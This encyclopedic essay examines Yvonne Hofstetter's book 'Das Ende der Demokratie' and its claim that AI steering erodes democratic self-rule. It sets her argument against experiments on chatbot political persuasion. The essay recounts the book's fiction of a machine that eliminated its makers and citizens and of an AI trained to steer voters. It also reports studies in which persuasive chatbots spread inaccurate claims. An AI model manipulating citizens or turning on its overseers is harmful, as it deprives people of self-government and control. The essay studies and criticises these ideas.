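# Yvonne Hofstetter's "Das Ende der Demokratie" (2016) and its argument that AI erodes democratic self-rule

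## The author, the book and the German debate it entered

*Das Ende der Demokratie* ("The End of Democracy") is a book by the German lawyer and AI entrepreneur Yvonne Hofstetter. C. Bertelsmann of Munich published it in autumn 2016. Its subtitle translates roughly as "how artificial intelligence is taking over politics and taking away our say". Hofstetter argues that machines erode self-rule by measuring people, predicting what they will do and steering them accordingly. Self-rule here means the capacity of citizens to decide, individually and together, how they live and are governed. She does not think its erosion is inevitable, and in her foreword she urges readers to make sure now that AI stays humane and under democratic control.

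In the foreword, Hofstetter wrote that it was fashionable to speculate about whether AI might one day break free, outsmart *Homo sapiens* and bring about its end. She found it a much more immediate question what becomes of free societies when ever better AI, linked into a kind of digital superorganism, comes within direct reach of the power that people hold over other people.

### A critic from inside the industry

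Hofstetter, born in 1966, studied law and worked for a while as a hotel manager before she went into technology, Jens-Christian Rabe reported in the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* in October 2016. Her Bonn-Rhein-Sieg University of Applied Sciences profile, *Prof Yvonne Hofstetter*, dates the move to 1999. She joined iXEC, a Munich start-up, as product manager for multi-agent systems, a form of AI in which many separate programs each pursue a task and react to one another. After a merger in 2001, she worked for EXE Technologies of Dallas, which sold supply-chain software, and from 2004 she ran the German branch of an Irish company for algorithmic currency trading. After the banking crisis of 2008 and 2009, she and colleagues from research and development founded Teramark Technologies, a machine-learning company.

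From 2013 she also wrote for the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, one of Germany's leading dailies, under headlines such as "Ein totalitäres System" ("A Totalitarian System"). Her first book, *Sie wissen alles* ("They Know Everything"), came out in 2014 and became a bestseller. It was about how intelligent machines enter people's lives.

Many Germans were warning about data collection by then, but few of them sold the technology, as Hofstetter did. In November 2014 she gave a lecture in the Bavarian parliament, which the Academy for Political Education in Tutzing printed as *Die Macht der Algorithmen* ("The Power of Algorithms", 2015). The academy's director, Ursula Münch, recommended her to the audience because she dealt every day with the things she criticised and knew what was technically feasible. Frank Schirrmacher, a publisher of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* and probably the country's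 best-known critic of digitalisation until his death in 2014, had called her a key figure in the debate about society's future. Her work on currency risk and supply chains qualified her to judge what such systems can compute, but running an AI company does not establish whether they can sway voters, because that depends on how people behave.

Münch told the same audience that some scientists and practitioners thought the debate overblown, a typical case of "German Angst". Others accepted that companies or states might abuse the data but expected regulation to deal with this. Two years later Rabe described a discussion in which anyone slightly sceptical was treated as an enemy of the future and anyone slightly optimistic as a slave of Silicon Valley. Hofstetter denied being an enemy of technology, pointing out to him that her company analysed large amounts of data for state clients and industry.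 The broadcaster Deutsche Welle had even introduced her as a self-declared AI evangelist in *Yvonne Hofstetter* (2014).

She also told Rabe that the publisher had suggested the new book's title, which he thought lurid. Although the title announces the end of democracy, in the foreword Hofstetter still leaves open whether machine intelligence and democracy are compatible.

### Half non-fiction, half story

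Hofstetter dedicated the book to the European Parliament. She describes her approach as eclectic, taking concepts from several sciences and applying them to the question of who rules in a digital age. She tells much of it as fiction, in which two scientists discuss what an AI would have to know to do politics and train a learning machine called Ai to be an artificial politician.

The prologue takes place in August 2101. A very old woman on a park bench tells an archivist, who turns out to be a hologram, about the years around 2033, when democracy ended. After a series of crises, a small group of experts called "the Monopoly" had offered the population a machine that would solve every problem. Those who accepted, the Followers, lived with it in "the Homeland", and the dissenters had to leave for "the Zone". According to the archivist's notes, this division ended the equality of citizens and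 so made democracy obsolete. No Follower rebelled, and the woman suggests they had no reason to, since the machine had relieved them of all their worries. The machine eventually disposed of its makers and then began disposing of the Followers, because it had never distinguished simulated people from living ones.

In the foreword, Hofstetter sets aside the fashionable speculation about runaway AI, but she then tells a story about a runaway AI. Her thesis needs only the earlier part of that story, in which people stop making decisions because it is comfortable not to.

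The 2018 paperback of *Das Ende der Demokratie* has 512 pages. After introducing Ai, Hofstetter discusses digitalisation and then complexity research, the study of systems whose many parts influence one another. The next chapters, "World Model" and "Collapse", centre on a simulated society. In one section, France leaves the eurozone in 2018, two years after the book came out. The last two chapters cover fundamental rights and political participation, and then remedies.

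Hofstetter opens the book with a passage from Hannah Arendt, who calls bureaucracy rule by Nobody and the most tyrannical form of government, because no one is left who could answer the question of what is going on. Below it she quotes Gideon Shimshon's remark that platforms have since replaced bureaucracy. Together, the quotations convey her worry better than the title does, because a country could keep its parliament and its elections and still have nobody to hold to account.

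### Big Data, cybernetics, nudging and Entmündigung

*Big Data* is the collection and automated analysis of very large amounts of data, here mostly about human behaviour. In her lecture, Hofstetter credited the term to marketing managers and said the technology behind it was old and came from the military. Her example was the airborne surveillance system AWACS. Its sensors pick up radio signals and radar echoes from an airspace, and computers and operators on board combine them to tell civilian aircraft from military ones and friend from foe. Engineers call this multisensor data fusion. In the civilian version, many of the sensors are in smartphones and collect data about the phones' owners. In surveys that Hofstetter cites, 56 percent of the Germans questioned in the summer of 2015 could not say what digitalisation was, and 92 percent had never heard of Big Data.

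*Cybernetics* is the study of controlling systems by feedback, which means measuring a system's state, comparing it with a goal, correcting the difference and measuring again. A thermostat does this with room temperature. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded the field in the 1940s and meant it to cover living organisms as well as machines. Hofstetter titles her section on it "the science of manipulation", which is more a judgment than a definition, since feedback control is also used to keep aircraft level.

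*Nudging* means influencing people's choices through the way options are presented, without forbidding any of them. A canteen nudges its customers when it puts fruit at eye level but still sells cake. The economist Richard Thaler, the idea's best-known advocate, likes to give the example of satellite navigation, according to Scientific American's *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* (2017). The driver switches on the device, enters the destination and chooses among the routes. Critics of nudging tend to accept this example but object when somebody else has chosen the goal.

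*Entmündigung* has no exact English equivalent. A person who is *mündig* has come of age and may decide for themselves. Entmündigung is the loss of that standing, and older German law used the word for a court's removal of an adult's legal capacity. Hofstetter's use of it draws on Immanuel Kant's 1784 essay "What is Enlightenment?", which defined enlightenment as the emergence from self-inflicted immaturity (*Unmündigkeit*), and immaturity as the inability to use one's understanding without another's guidance. Hofstetter's publisher borrowed Kant's phrase to advertise the book, declaring that the return to self-inflicted immaturity had begun, in smart and self-optimising dress.

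In the subtitle, the blame for the citizens' condition falls on AI, whereas in Kant's phrase it falls on the citizens themselves. The old woman in the prologue is closer to Kant when she says that the Followers wanted only what the machine wanted.

### The Digital Manifesto

Hofstetter had already set out much of this with eight co-authors in "Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur" ("Digital Democracy Instead of Data Dictatorship"), known as the Digital Manifesto. According to the publication note in Helbing, Frey and colleagues' *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* (2017), the German original came out in 2015 in the magazine *Spektrum der Wissenschaft*. The text refers to a European Court of Justice ruling of 6 October 2015, which places it in the last months of that year. *Scientific American*, the sister magazine, ran the English version in February 2017.

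The first name on the list is Dirk Helbing, a professor of computational social science at ETH Zurich. The others, besides Hofstetter, are the economist Bruno S. Frey, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the biologist Ernst Hafen, the science studies scholar Michael Hagner, the ethicist Jeroen van den Hoven, the database specialist Roberto V. Zicari and Andrej Zwitter, who works on international relations and ethics. Hofstetter is the only one listed as the head of a company.

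*Digitale Demokratie statt Datendiktatur*, by Helbing, Frey and seven colleagues (German reprint, 2017), starts from Wiener. Researchers had long dreamed of steering the economy and society by feedback but lacked the technology. Helbing, Frey and their colleagues thought it had now arrived. Search engines and recommendation platforms had begun by suggesting products, often so well suited to users that people took the resulting decisions for their own. Next they expected "persuasive computing", which could lead users through whole sequences of actions. Governments, meanwhile, had taken up nudging to make citizens live more healthily or pollute less. They called the combination of Big Data and nudging "Big Nudging", and compared it to a digital sceptre with which a ruler could govern efficiently without involving citizens in democratic procedures.

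They doubted that such a ruler would succeed. They argued that opinions form in surprising ways and that in a complex society, an improvement in one place almost always makes something worse in another. Fitness bracelets from health insurers, for example, might reduce heart disease but lead to more hip operations. Their second example was the swine flu epidemic of 2009, when the authorities urged everyone to get vaccinated and some of those vaccinated developed narcolepsy. The nine wrote that it was lucky more people had not taken part. This example is weaker because they counted the side effect but left out any illness the vaccine prevented.

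Yet they also feared that Big Nudging would work. Whoever controls the technology could win over undecided voters almost undetectably and so gain power. They added that a single search engine had about 90 percent of the European market. In Scientific American, Gigerenzer supported the point with a study from India's 2014 election. Undecided voters looked up three candidates on a search engine that, unknown to the voters, ranked pages favourable to one candidate first. Gigerenzer put the estimated gain from such manipulation at 20 percentage points among the undecided.

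The two views are compatible if steering is strong enough to tip a close vote but too crude to run a society. The nine did not spell this out. They conceded that manipulative technologies had so far worked only in part, and the size of the effect outside an experiment still has to be established.

They used China as an example of where this might lead. Citing reports current at the time, they wrote that every Chinese citizen was to receive a points account, the "Citizen Score", which would determine credit terms and whether its holder could enter certain professions or travel to Europe. Web browsing and the conduct of friends would count towards it. The nine were inconsistent about whether the scheme had begun, describing it as a plan in the main text and as already under way in a separate box on China. Their claims, made in 2015 about a scheme in preparation, are not evidence of what China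 later built.

The nine's lesson depends less on the details. They argued that if similar principles spread to democracies, it would hardly matter whether the state or powerful companies set the rules. People would no longer choose freely, because the wrong choices would carry a penalty. Errors in the algorithms would lead to a new kind of arbitrary treatment that people could barely defend themselves against. And if somebody else set the goal by which the system scored everyone, individuals would have no room to develop in their own way, and pluralism would disappear too.

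So they saw society at a crossroads between "Feudalism 2.0", in which a few decision-makers control ever more powerful algorithms and citizens become subjects again, and "Democracy 2.0", built on digital self-determination. This is an effective appeal, but as a forecast it omits the undramatic middle course that Münch had mentioned in Munich, in which regulators contain the abuses one by one and neither system comes about.

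The ten principles for reaching Democracy 2.0 were:

1. decentralise information systems;
2. support participation and informational self-determination, meaning people's control over data about themselves;
3. improve transparency, to earn more trust;
4. reduce the distortion and pollution of information;
5. let users control their own information filters;
6. promote social and economic diversity;
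7. make technical systems better at working together;
8. create digital assistants and tools for coordination;
9. support collective intelligence;
10. promote the *Mündigkeit* of citizens in the digital world, a "digital enlightenment".

In the Scientific American translation, the last of these became a call for "responsible behavior" by citizens. That is a different demand, because people who are mündig decide for themselves and may decide irresponsibly.

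The list does not name a law or an authority. In a companion text, *Eine Strategie für das digitale Zeitalter*, Helbing, Frey and colleagues called it completely unacceptable to use Big Data and AI for the *Entmündigung* (disempowerment) of citizens. The English version has firmer proposals, including a right to a copy of one's personal data, penalties for unauthorised use, and making leading scientific institutions trustees of data and algorithms that are beyond democratic control.

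The German computing journal FIfF-Kommunikation (2015) summarised the manifesto in its fourth issue of the year. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, was arguing along similar lines. In a December 2015 article in the weekly *Die Zeit*, which Deutsche Telekom's *Of digital rights and digital manifestos* discusses alongside the manifesto, he proposed a set of digital rights and insisted that politics could no longer abdicate responsibility for shaping digitalisation. Hofstetter signed the foreword to her book eight months after his article appeared.

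## How measurement and prediction are supposed to become control

The idea that a machine could steer a society comes from control engineering, which was also Hofstetter's business. Scientific American described her company's products as digital control systems, which work by feedback. A program that protects an exporter against swings in the dollar, for example, collects prices, works out how much of the firm's money is at risk, forecasts where the exchange rate may go, decides how many dollars to sell and sells them. Then it collects the new prices and starts again.

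Hofstetter describes Ai, the artificial politician of her story, in much the same terms. Ai collects data, uses them to assess the situation, calculates forecasts and makes decisions, which Hofstetter says people expect of every machine intelligence in the digital age. To close the loop, the decision has to change what people do, and the machine has to measure them again to find out whether it did. She also applies the sequence to life in general, saying that digitalisation measures, stores, analyses and predicts everything in order to steer and optimise it.

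### From the smartphone to the forecast

Data collection starts with the smartphone, which Hofstetter calls a measuring device that can also make phone calls. Its owners reveal their intentions when they search online, send a message or look up their location. Objects give off data too. In her example, a T-shirt with a small transmitter sends data about its time on the shop shelf, in the fitting room, at the till and later in the washing machine. She writes that digitalisation removes the difference between a blouse and a person, because both move around while giving off data.

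Data of this kind record what people did. The book's blurb goes further and says that Big Data stores our behaviour and artificial intelligences analyse our intentions. *Das Zerstörungspotenzial von Big Data und Künstlicher Intelligenz für die Demokratie* (Hesse 2020) quotes this line and gives an example of such analysis. The psychologist Michal Kosinski derived personality profiles from Facebook likes alone, and campaigns could use such profiles to tailor advertising to very small groups of voters. Hesse finds the method impressive but notes the dispute over whether it decided Donald Trump's election in 2016. Inferring intentions from behaviour can go wrong, because someone who looks up the symptoms of diabetes may be ill, have an ill father or be writing an essay.

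The next steps are the forecast and the decision. By 2016, Hofstetter writes, machines were already assessing and predicting people's health, credit risk, shopping and housing, and even whether someone was a "good" citizen. An insurer or credit agency may use such a profile to decide about a customer, who might never hear of it. People also ask machines for advice and follow it, for instance when an app recommends investments. Hofstetter's explanation is that many people cannot cope with the amount of information and interaction in a networked society, so they are glad of the help, and anyone who relies on the recommendation no longer has to decide.

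But a good forecast does not by itself give anyone control. A model can predict that a man will stay at home on election day just by finding similar people who stayed at home before. To get him to vote, a campaign needs to know whether a phone call would change what he does, and nobody can observe him both with and without the call. The usual solution is an experiment in which the campaign calls a random half of a large group and compares turnout in the two halves. Large platforms are well placed to run such experiments. In the Digital Manifesto, Helbing and colleagues complained that Facebook and the dating site OkCupid had publicly admitted to experimenting on their users. A company can therefore learn how to influence people, but it has to experiment on them to do so, because collecting more data about them is not enough.

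### The hurricane analogy

Hofstetter uses hurricane research to show how forecasts can change behaviour. When a storm threatens the American east coast, researchers fly into it and drop sensors into the eye wall, the ring of cloud where the wind is fastest. Computers analyse the readings and forecast the storm's direction and strength. Radio, television and online media pass on the warnings, and residents secure their houses or leave. She points out that the data and forecasts steer the behaviour of citizens, not the weather, and very much for the citizens' own good. She then says that researchers have begun to analyse society in a similar way, with smartphones as the sensors that somebody has dropped over our heads.

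Forecasters can get a great many people to move with information alone, without any power over the storm. The comparison holds in this important respect, and it also shows that steering people is not wrong in itself.

In hurricane research, sensors measure the storm and the warning goes to residents, but smartphones measure the same people the forecaster wants to influence. This makes forecasting harder, because people may react to a prediction about themselves, whereas a storm does not react to the weather report. If polls show a party well ahead, for example, some of its supporters may not bother to vote.

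The residents and the forecaster also share an aim, since both want the residents to survive. The residents know they are being warned, by whom and why, and a day or two later everyone can see whether the hurricane came. By contrast, a bank that refuses a loan because a model predicts the applicant will not repay it is protecting its own money. The applicant may not know the model exists, and without a loan nobody will find out whether the prediction was right. The analogy therefore supports Hofstetter's claim that forecasts can steer people, but the cases that worry her lack the features that make a hurricane warning acceptable.

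### Scott's experiment

Scott, the scientist in the book's story, wants to extend the loop to government. He reasons that if Big Data can record and analyse millions of people, machines and businesses to manipulate their behaviour, the obvious next step is to regulate a whole society the same way. In a fully digitalised Germany, an intelligent machine would set policy guidelines in place of the chancellor, and other European countries would have a "premier machine" instead of a prime minister. In a weaker version, the machine would be a digital assistant that only proposes decisions.

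A retired finance minister recently said that nobody can automate a politician, because politicians often decide by gut feeling. This sounds to Scott like the reflex of a layman who hopes that humans are unique. He thinks scientists proved long ago that machines can improve on human decisions, but he doesn't address who decides what counts as an improvement.

In his experiment, Scott uses learning machines to simulate a free democratic society, then places another, Ai, in the simulation so that it can learn to influence that society politically. A simulation makes sense because Ai has to make many mistakes to learn, and no country can repeat the same election a thousand times. But Ai learns only from simulated citizens, so it will share any errors the simulation contains about real ones. Scott has no doubt that the experiment will work, because other AIs solve problems of similar difficulty.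 This argument is weak because a machine gets quick, clear feedback on its performance in a game or a currency market, but not when it tries to influence a society.

Hofstetter has Scott build the machine with good intentions, to prevent a "political accident" in Europe. Its name, Ai, is both the English abbreviation for artificial intelligence and a Japanese woman's name meaning "love". Ai is meant to forecast the condition of Europe's free societies and learn a strategy that strengthens them against antidemocratic forces. Scott's hypothesis, which may be only a dream, is that societies can go through the digital transformation and keep democracy, the rule of law and respect for each person's plans for their own life. He is also prepared for absurd results. For example, Ai might suggest creating a superintelligent artificial predator to disable the apps, algorithms and robots that threaten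 human nature.

So Scott hopes to save democracy by steering its citizens. When technology companies aim to steer consumers worldwide, Hofstetter calls it undemocratic because consumers are also citizens with rights. She does not excuse Scott, her scientist, either. The chapter begins with his sudden thought that he is now only the machine's sensor, and it ends with the announcement that he will come to understand why hubris and indifference together make the digital transformation as dangerous as the atomic bomb.

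The book's later simulations have dates. Under "Simulation 2018", the section headings run from a summer in Paris to France's exit from the eurozone, permanent controls at its borders and "what was left of work". "Simulation 2025" has the heading "the great changeover", with high productivity but fewer jobs. These are scenarios that work out what could happen under certain assumptions, so they do not turn out wrong the way a forecast does when the year has passed.

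Still, they can be compared with what happened. France has kept the euro. It had already brought back checks at its borders with other Schengen countries in November 2015, before the book came out, and it kept renewing them for more than ten years, formally as a temporary measure. On jobs, the evidence is mixed. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (2026) reported that permanent hiring of young people in France had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in the total number of employees. "Fewer jobs" may therefore be true for some people at the start of their careers, but it is not yet true for the workforce as a whole.

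### Can a machine move voters?

Scott's plan assumes that a machine can get people to think or do something they otherwise would not. Researchers have since tested this with conversational AI. In the largest test, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 UK adults talked to one of 19 language models, which the researchers had told to argue for a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

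The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people 9.4 points towards the model's position. The researchers estimated that a model combining the most effective methods would move people 15.9 points. After a month, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained. If the same share of the average effect lasted, between three and four points would remain.

That is a large effect for one short chat, but the results do not fit Hofstetter's account of the loop, in which power comes from data about the individual. The researchers gave some models the participants' initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in other versions added details such as age, gender and party. This personalisation increased the effect by only 0.43 points on average. The most effective instruction they tried was to pack the conversation with facts and evidence, which requires no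 knowledge of the listener.

This makes *Entmündigung* a doubtful word for what happened in these conversations. People who change their minds because they heard good reasons are using their own understanding, as Kant wanted. They are in a worse position if the reasons are false, and many were. In the most persuasive conditions, about 30 percent of checkable claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average.

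An experiment published in *Nature* was closer to a real election. More than 2,000 Americans talked for about six minutes to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, a summary from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. The Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. That was about four times the average effect of political advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger still. David Rand, one of the researchers, said in *Scientific American* that the effect was not huge but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign ads. Such a shift doesn't necessarily change a vote, since a Trump supporter who moves from 10 to 14 on the scale will still vote for Trump.

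*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can also get people to act. The 14,779 UK participants talked to an AI model about either one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, or a neutral topic. To count as having signed, they had to enter their name and email address on a separate website. The persuasive conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

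The versions of the AI that changed opinions most were not the ones that collected the most signatures. Across the 15 conditions of the first study, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, practically zero. Further analysis showed that opinions changed mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, while the additional signatures came mainly from people who already did.

This is a problem for anyone trying to build Scott's loop, because measuring people's opinions by machine reveals little about how to get them to act. But the data that Hofstetter worries about could still help to mobilise people who already agree, by showing who they are.

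AI has also overtaken skilled human persuaders, at least in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI still shifted people's views 4.6 points further. It normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did only as well as debaters who had by then received extra coaching. Its advantage seems to come more from how much it can say in a given time than from any special insight into the listener.

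In the British experiments, the researchers paid people to take part in the conversations, which a campaign cannot usually do. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, therefore divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. A chatbot that moves its users by four points but reaches only one voter in ten moves the electorate by 0.4 points on average. The need to reach voters favours companies whose chatbots people already use. Hackenburg and colleagues note in the debating study that hundreds of millions of people talk to a chatbot every week, and some of those conversations are about politics. Hofstetter's concern about private companies is more plausible on this point than her concern about sensors.

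### When control is clumsy

The Digital Manifesto contains an objection to Hofstetter's own mechanism: society is too complex for precise control. Besides surprises and side effects, Helbing and colleagues pointed to delay. Public opinion shifts slowly, and by the time the consequences show up, they are hard to reverse. The same difficulty arises in a shower with a long pipe, where the water stays cold, so one turns the tap further, and a moment later it is scalding. The manifesto's example was resentment of minorities or migrants, which can easily get out of hand.

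They also doubted central control in general, because the amount of data grows faster than computers can process it, and a central machine therefore leaves out local knowledge it needs for a good solution. They wrote that local control is often better in systems that change a lot and are hard to predict, and they thought this applied even to a city's traffic lights.

Hofstetter presents complexity research as a help to would-be controllers. It explains how opinions form, how epidemics spread and how financial markets work, she writes, and some scientists already want to compute a simulation of the world as a basis for the "right" political decisions (her quotation marks). But people can understand how a system works in general and still be unable to predict it in detail. Meteorologists, for example, understand the atmosphere very well but cannot say whether it will rain on a given day three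 months from now.

The complexity objection is much stronger against Scott's aim of keeping a whole society on course for years than against a campaign that only has to win in November. Feedback does not require long-range prediction, just as a thermostat does not need next week's weather forecast. A campaign can test two messages on Monday, drop the weaker one on Friday and repeat this until the election, without any theory of society. The experiments support this modest kind of steering but not Scott's, because they measured people one at a time, after a conversation or two and at most a month later. They did not test what happens when new opinions spread among friends, or when several parties send out chatbots against one another.

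Companies and governments that try to control people can do harm even if control works badly. They would still have to collect the data, so citizens would lose their privacy whether or not the attempt succeeded. A lender can refuse somebody a loan because of a forecast, whether it is right or wrong. If the 2025 experiments are a guide, those who tune their models to persuade will also spread more false claims.

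Helbing and colleagues also expected polarisation. They argued that manipulation goes unnoticed only if its suggestions fit what a person already thinks. Repetition then strengthens existing leanings, until people mostly hear their own opinions back and separate groups no longer understand one another. This can happen without anyone intending it. As evidence they pointed to the United States, where Democrats and Republicans had drifted so far apart that compromise had become almost impossible. That is weak evidence, since the parties had been moving apart for decades before personalised feeds existed.

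## Why optimisation would displace political choice

Even a machine that steered society perfectly would have to steer it somewhere, and Hofstetter fears that citizens would no longer decide where. She makes her case in scenes and asides and never sets it out formally. Put in order, it has five premises:

1. Anyone who regards people as machines will come to see steering them as justified optimisation.
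2. An optimising machine needs a goal, and somebody other than the citizens sets it.
3. Technology companies steer consumers from above, although consumers are also citizens with rights.
4. People hand over decisions willingly because it is convenient.
5. Nobody then answers for the result.

The conclusion is that self-rule empties out while parliaments, courts and elections carry on. None of this requires a hostile machine.

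### People as machines

Hofstetter calls the digitised human being *Homo informaticus*, a mere neuro-biochemical machine that is quickly displacing the free, self-determined person of the Enlightenment. She argues that if people were only machines and society one algorithm among many, somebody would sooner or later find room for improvement. To that person, a steered society would seem mathematically logical as well as tempting.

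But a fact about what people are does not entitle anyone to steer them. A surgeon who thinks of the heart as a pump still needs the patient's consent to operate. Many philosophers who believe that humans are entirely physical defend civil liberties without contradicting themselves, and rulers who believed in immortal souls have steered their subjects ruthlessly.

The premise is more convincing as a remark about habits of mind. An engineer can tune a machine without anyone's consent, and officials who think of voters in the same way may never notice that they needed consent. Hofstetter asks whether optimisation is always humane. It's a good question because "optimise" sounds like making things better, but it only means making some chosen quantity as large or as small as possible.

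### Who sets the weights

An *objective function* is the quantity that an optimiser maximises or minimises. An exporter who buys a currency program can easily state its goal, which is to limit the firm's losses. A society would find this harder because it wants many things that conflict.

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. A government has to choose between two policies. Experts give policy A a score of 8 for growth and 2 for privacy, and policy B a score of 5 for growth and 6 for privacy. To rank them, a machine needs to know how much growth matters compared with privacy. Somebody therefore gives growth a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and privacy gets the rest, 1 − *w*. The totals are:

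- A: 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 6*w*
- B: 5*w* + 6(1 − *w*) = 6 − *w*

A wins if 2 + 6*w* is larger than 6 − *w*, so *w* must exceed 4/7, or about 0.57. With equal weights, B wins by 5.5 to 5. With a weight of 0.6 on growth, A wins by 5.6 to 5.4. The machine can calculate the ranking for any weight, but it cannot justify one weight over another. Even data on how much growth people have given up for privacy in the past would not establish how much they ought to give up now.

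Scott imagines assistants that recommend policies fairly, without ideology or influence from lobbyists. In the example, however, the choice of *w* reflects an ideology, and a lobbyist who can shift *w* by a tenth does not need to persuade any members of parliament. The scores can also be disputed. If the experts raise A's privacy score from 2 to 3, A needs only a *w* above 1/2 to win.

Citizens could set the weight themselves through parliament, which would vote on it and leave the calculation to the machine, much as the British government sets an inflation target and leaves interest rates to the Bank of England. This might even improve on ordinary politics, where the weights are usually hidden in a compromise that nobody has to explain.

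Letting a machine decide from weights that citizens supply would work for some decisions, but somebody has to choose how to combine the weights, and that is a political decision too. Suppose three citizens would give growth weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, and the first two prefer option B to option A. B would win a vote, but a machine that used the average weight, 0.63, would pick A. A government would also need weights for everything it cares about, and anything it forgot would count for nothing. And people often discover what they value only when a case affects them; someone may favour growth until she learns that the database in question includes her own medical file.

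So it is not inevitable that somebody else sets the goal. Scott chooses Ai's goal himself, and companies design their products to suit their own business, but a parliament could keep control of the goal if it was prepared to reopen the question regularly. Hofstetter is not entirely consistent here. She warns of disaster if developers fail to build rules into their machines that serve society and do not harm it, but this would leave the developers to decide what serves society.

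### The freedom to choose a phone

Hofstetter distinguishes the freedom of the consumer from the freedom of the citizen, and argues that the citizen's freedom needs protection from companies as well. She is answering a reply that critics of Silicon Valley often hear, that people have never been freer to choose among products. For example, a shopper choosing between two phones that both track their owners can get a law passed against the tracking only by acting as a citizen.

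Hofstetter doubts that users can leave a large platform as easily as unhappy customers can leave a supermarket. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, and someone who leaves Facebook cannot take their friends along. This difference would weaken a reply that companies could make, that every shop tries to influence its customers and nobody calls a supermarket undemocratic for having an unelected manager. She also criticises Germany's competition authority for its view that Google's search engine was outside its remit because searching was free and so there was no market. She objects that users pay with their data. German lawmakers accepted the general point in 2017, when they wrote into competition law that a free service can form a market.

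This is a good argument against monopolies, but people who cannot leave a music service can still vote and govern themselves. The argument matters for democracy when the same company also controls how citizens find their news or owns the chatbot with which they discuss an election.

### Convenience, and taking a decision back

The old woman in the prologue remembers that the machine helped the Followers to decide and gave them an easy, comfortable life. She asks what was supposed to be bad about that. Her question is fair, because people already leave decisions to doctors, tax advisers and members of parliament, and representative democracy depends on such delegation. As long as people can take a decision back, delegating it seems to be an exercise of self-rule rather than a loss of it.

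Besides a legal right to take back control, people need an alternative and enough knowledge to notice when something has gone wrong. Members of parliament face election rivals who have every reason to point out their mistakes. In the Homeland, the only alternative was the Zone, and the Followers gradually lost whatever abilities the machine could not quantify, such as feelings and values. The archivist notes that they became machine accessories. In a milder case, a driver who has used satellite navigation for ten years can switch it off at any time but may not find his way home without it.

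Augstein (2017), in *Reclaim Autonomy*, a collection to which Hofstetter contributed, gives an example from government, taken from an article by Frank Schirrmacher. After a volcano erupted in Iceland in 2010, a computer simulation in Britain indicated that dust dangerous to aircraft engines was drifting over Europe, and air traffic stopped. Augstein writes that no measurements supported the simulation's result, and that the authorities in practice had no discretion left and had to act like algorithms.

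But the authorities did take the decision back, and within a week they had reopened most of the airspace, after test flights and with new limits for ash. The simulation was also not the only constraint, because aviation guidance at the time was to avoid ash at any concentration. In the terms of the example above, people had given safety all the weight long before the eruption, and they changed this when it became too expensive. The airlines could demand the change because they were large and were losing a lot of money, whereas an applicant turned down by a bank's model has much less influence.

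People have mostly declined open offers to hand politics to a machine. Kayser-Bril lists several attempts in *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, an article for the research organisation AlgorithmWatch. Andrew Gray, who stood for the British parliament as an "AI-powered" candidate, received 99 votes out of about 36,000. Victor Miller, who wanted an AI to help run the city of Cheyenne, Wyoming, received 327 out of 11,500 in 2024. Neither result is strong evidence, since unknown candidates without a party rarely do well. Hofstetter also does not expect the question to be put to voters. She wonders whether scientists need to build an artificial politician at all, or whether power is already shifting slowly and imperceptibly.

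### Rule by Nobody

Hannah Arendt called bureaucracy rule by Nobody, though she was describing offices full of people. In a fully developed bureaucracy, she wrote in The New York Review of Books, there is nobody left to argue with or to complain to. Officials still make decisions, so she insisted that this "is not no-rule". It is a tyranny without a tyrant, because every official can truthfully say he only applied the regulations. In a passage from her book *On Violence*, quoted in First Things' *Tyranny of Nobody*, she adds that people can neither locate responsibility nor identify the enemy.

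Gideon Shimshon's comment that platforms have replaced bureaucracy seems at first to be a poor fit here, because platforms belong to well-known companies. Hofstetter names Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Rule by the heads of five companies would be oligarchy, the rule of the few, which Arendt includes in her list of traditional forms of government, so she would not have needed a new term for it.

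Both descriptions can be true of the same company. Suppose a woman's online shop disappears from the search results. She can easily find out who owns the search engine, but she may not find anyone there who can tell her why it happened, because the ranking came from a model trained on billions of clicks. The owner is still responsible for running such a system.

Still, Hofstetter has to be careful with the comparison. Citizens know whom to sue and regulate if companies rule, but have no one to turn to if nobody does. Executives would be glad to have people believe that nobody rules, since "the algorithm did it" is a convenient excuse. In most cases somebody chose the system, paid for it and could switch it off. When nobody is held responsible for what it does, it is usually because no law requires it.

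Much of this also applied to older technocracy, the rule of experts. In the early nineteenth century, Henri de Saint-Simon wanted to replace government with administration, and economists have long put weights on lives, time and clean air when they compare the costs and benefits of a policy. The problem of who sets *w* is older than AI, but AI changes how the decision reaches people. A planning ministry usually issues the same rule to everyone, and those who dislike it can read it, meet and protest. A learning system can treat each person differently and change that treatment overnight, so people may never find out that they share a complaint. Parliament can also summon an expert and demand reasons, but in the prologue even the experts have stepped back, because the official doctrine is that no human, however clever, can master problems as complex as cancer, climate change and the financial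 markets.

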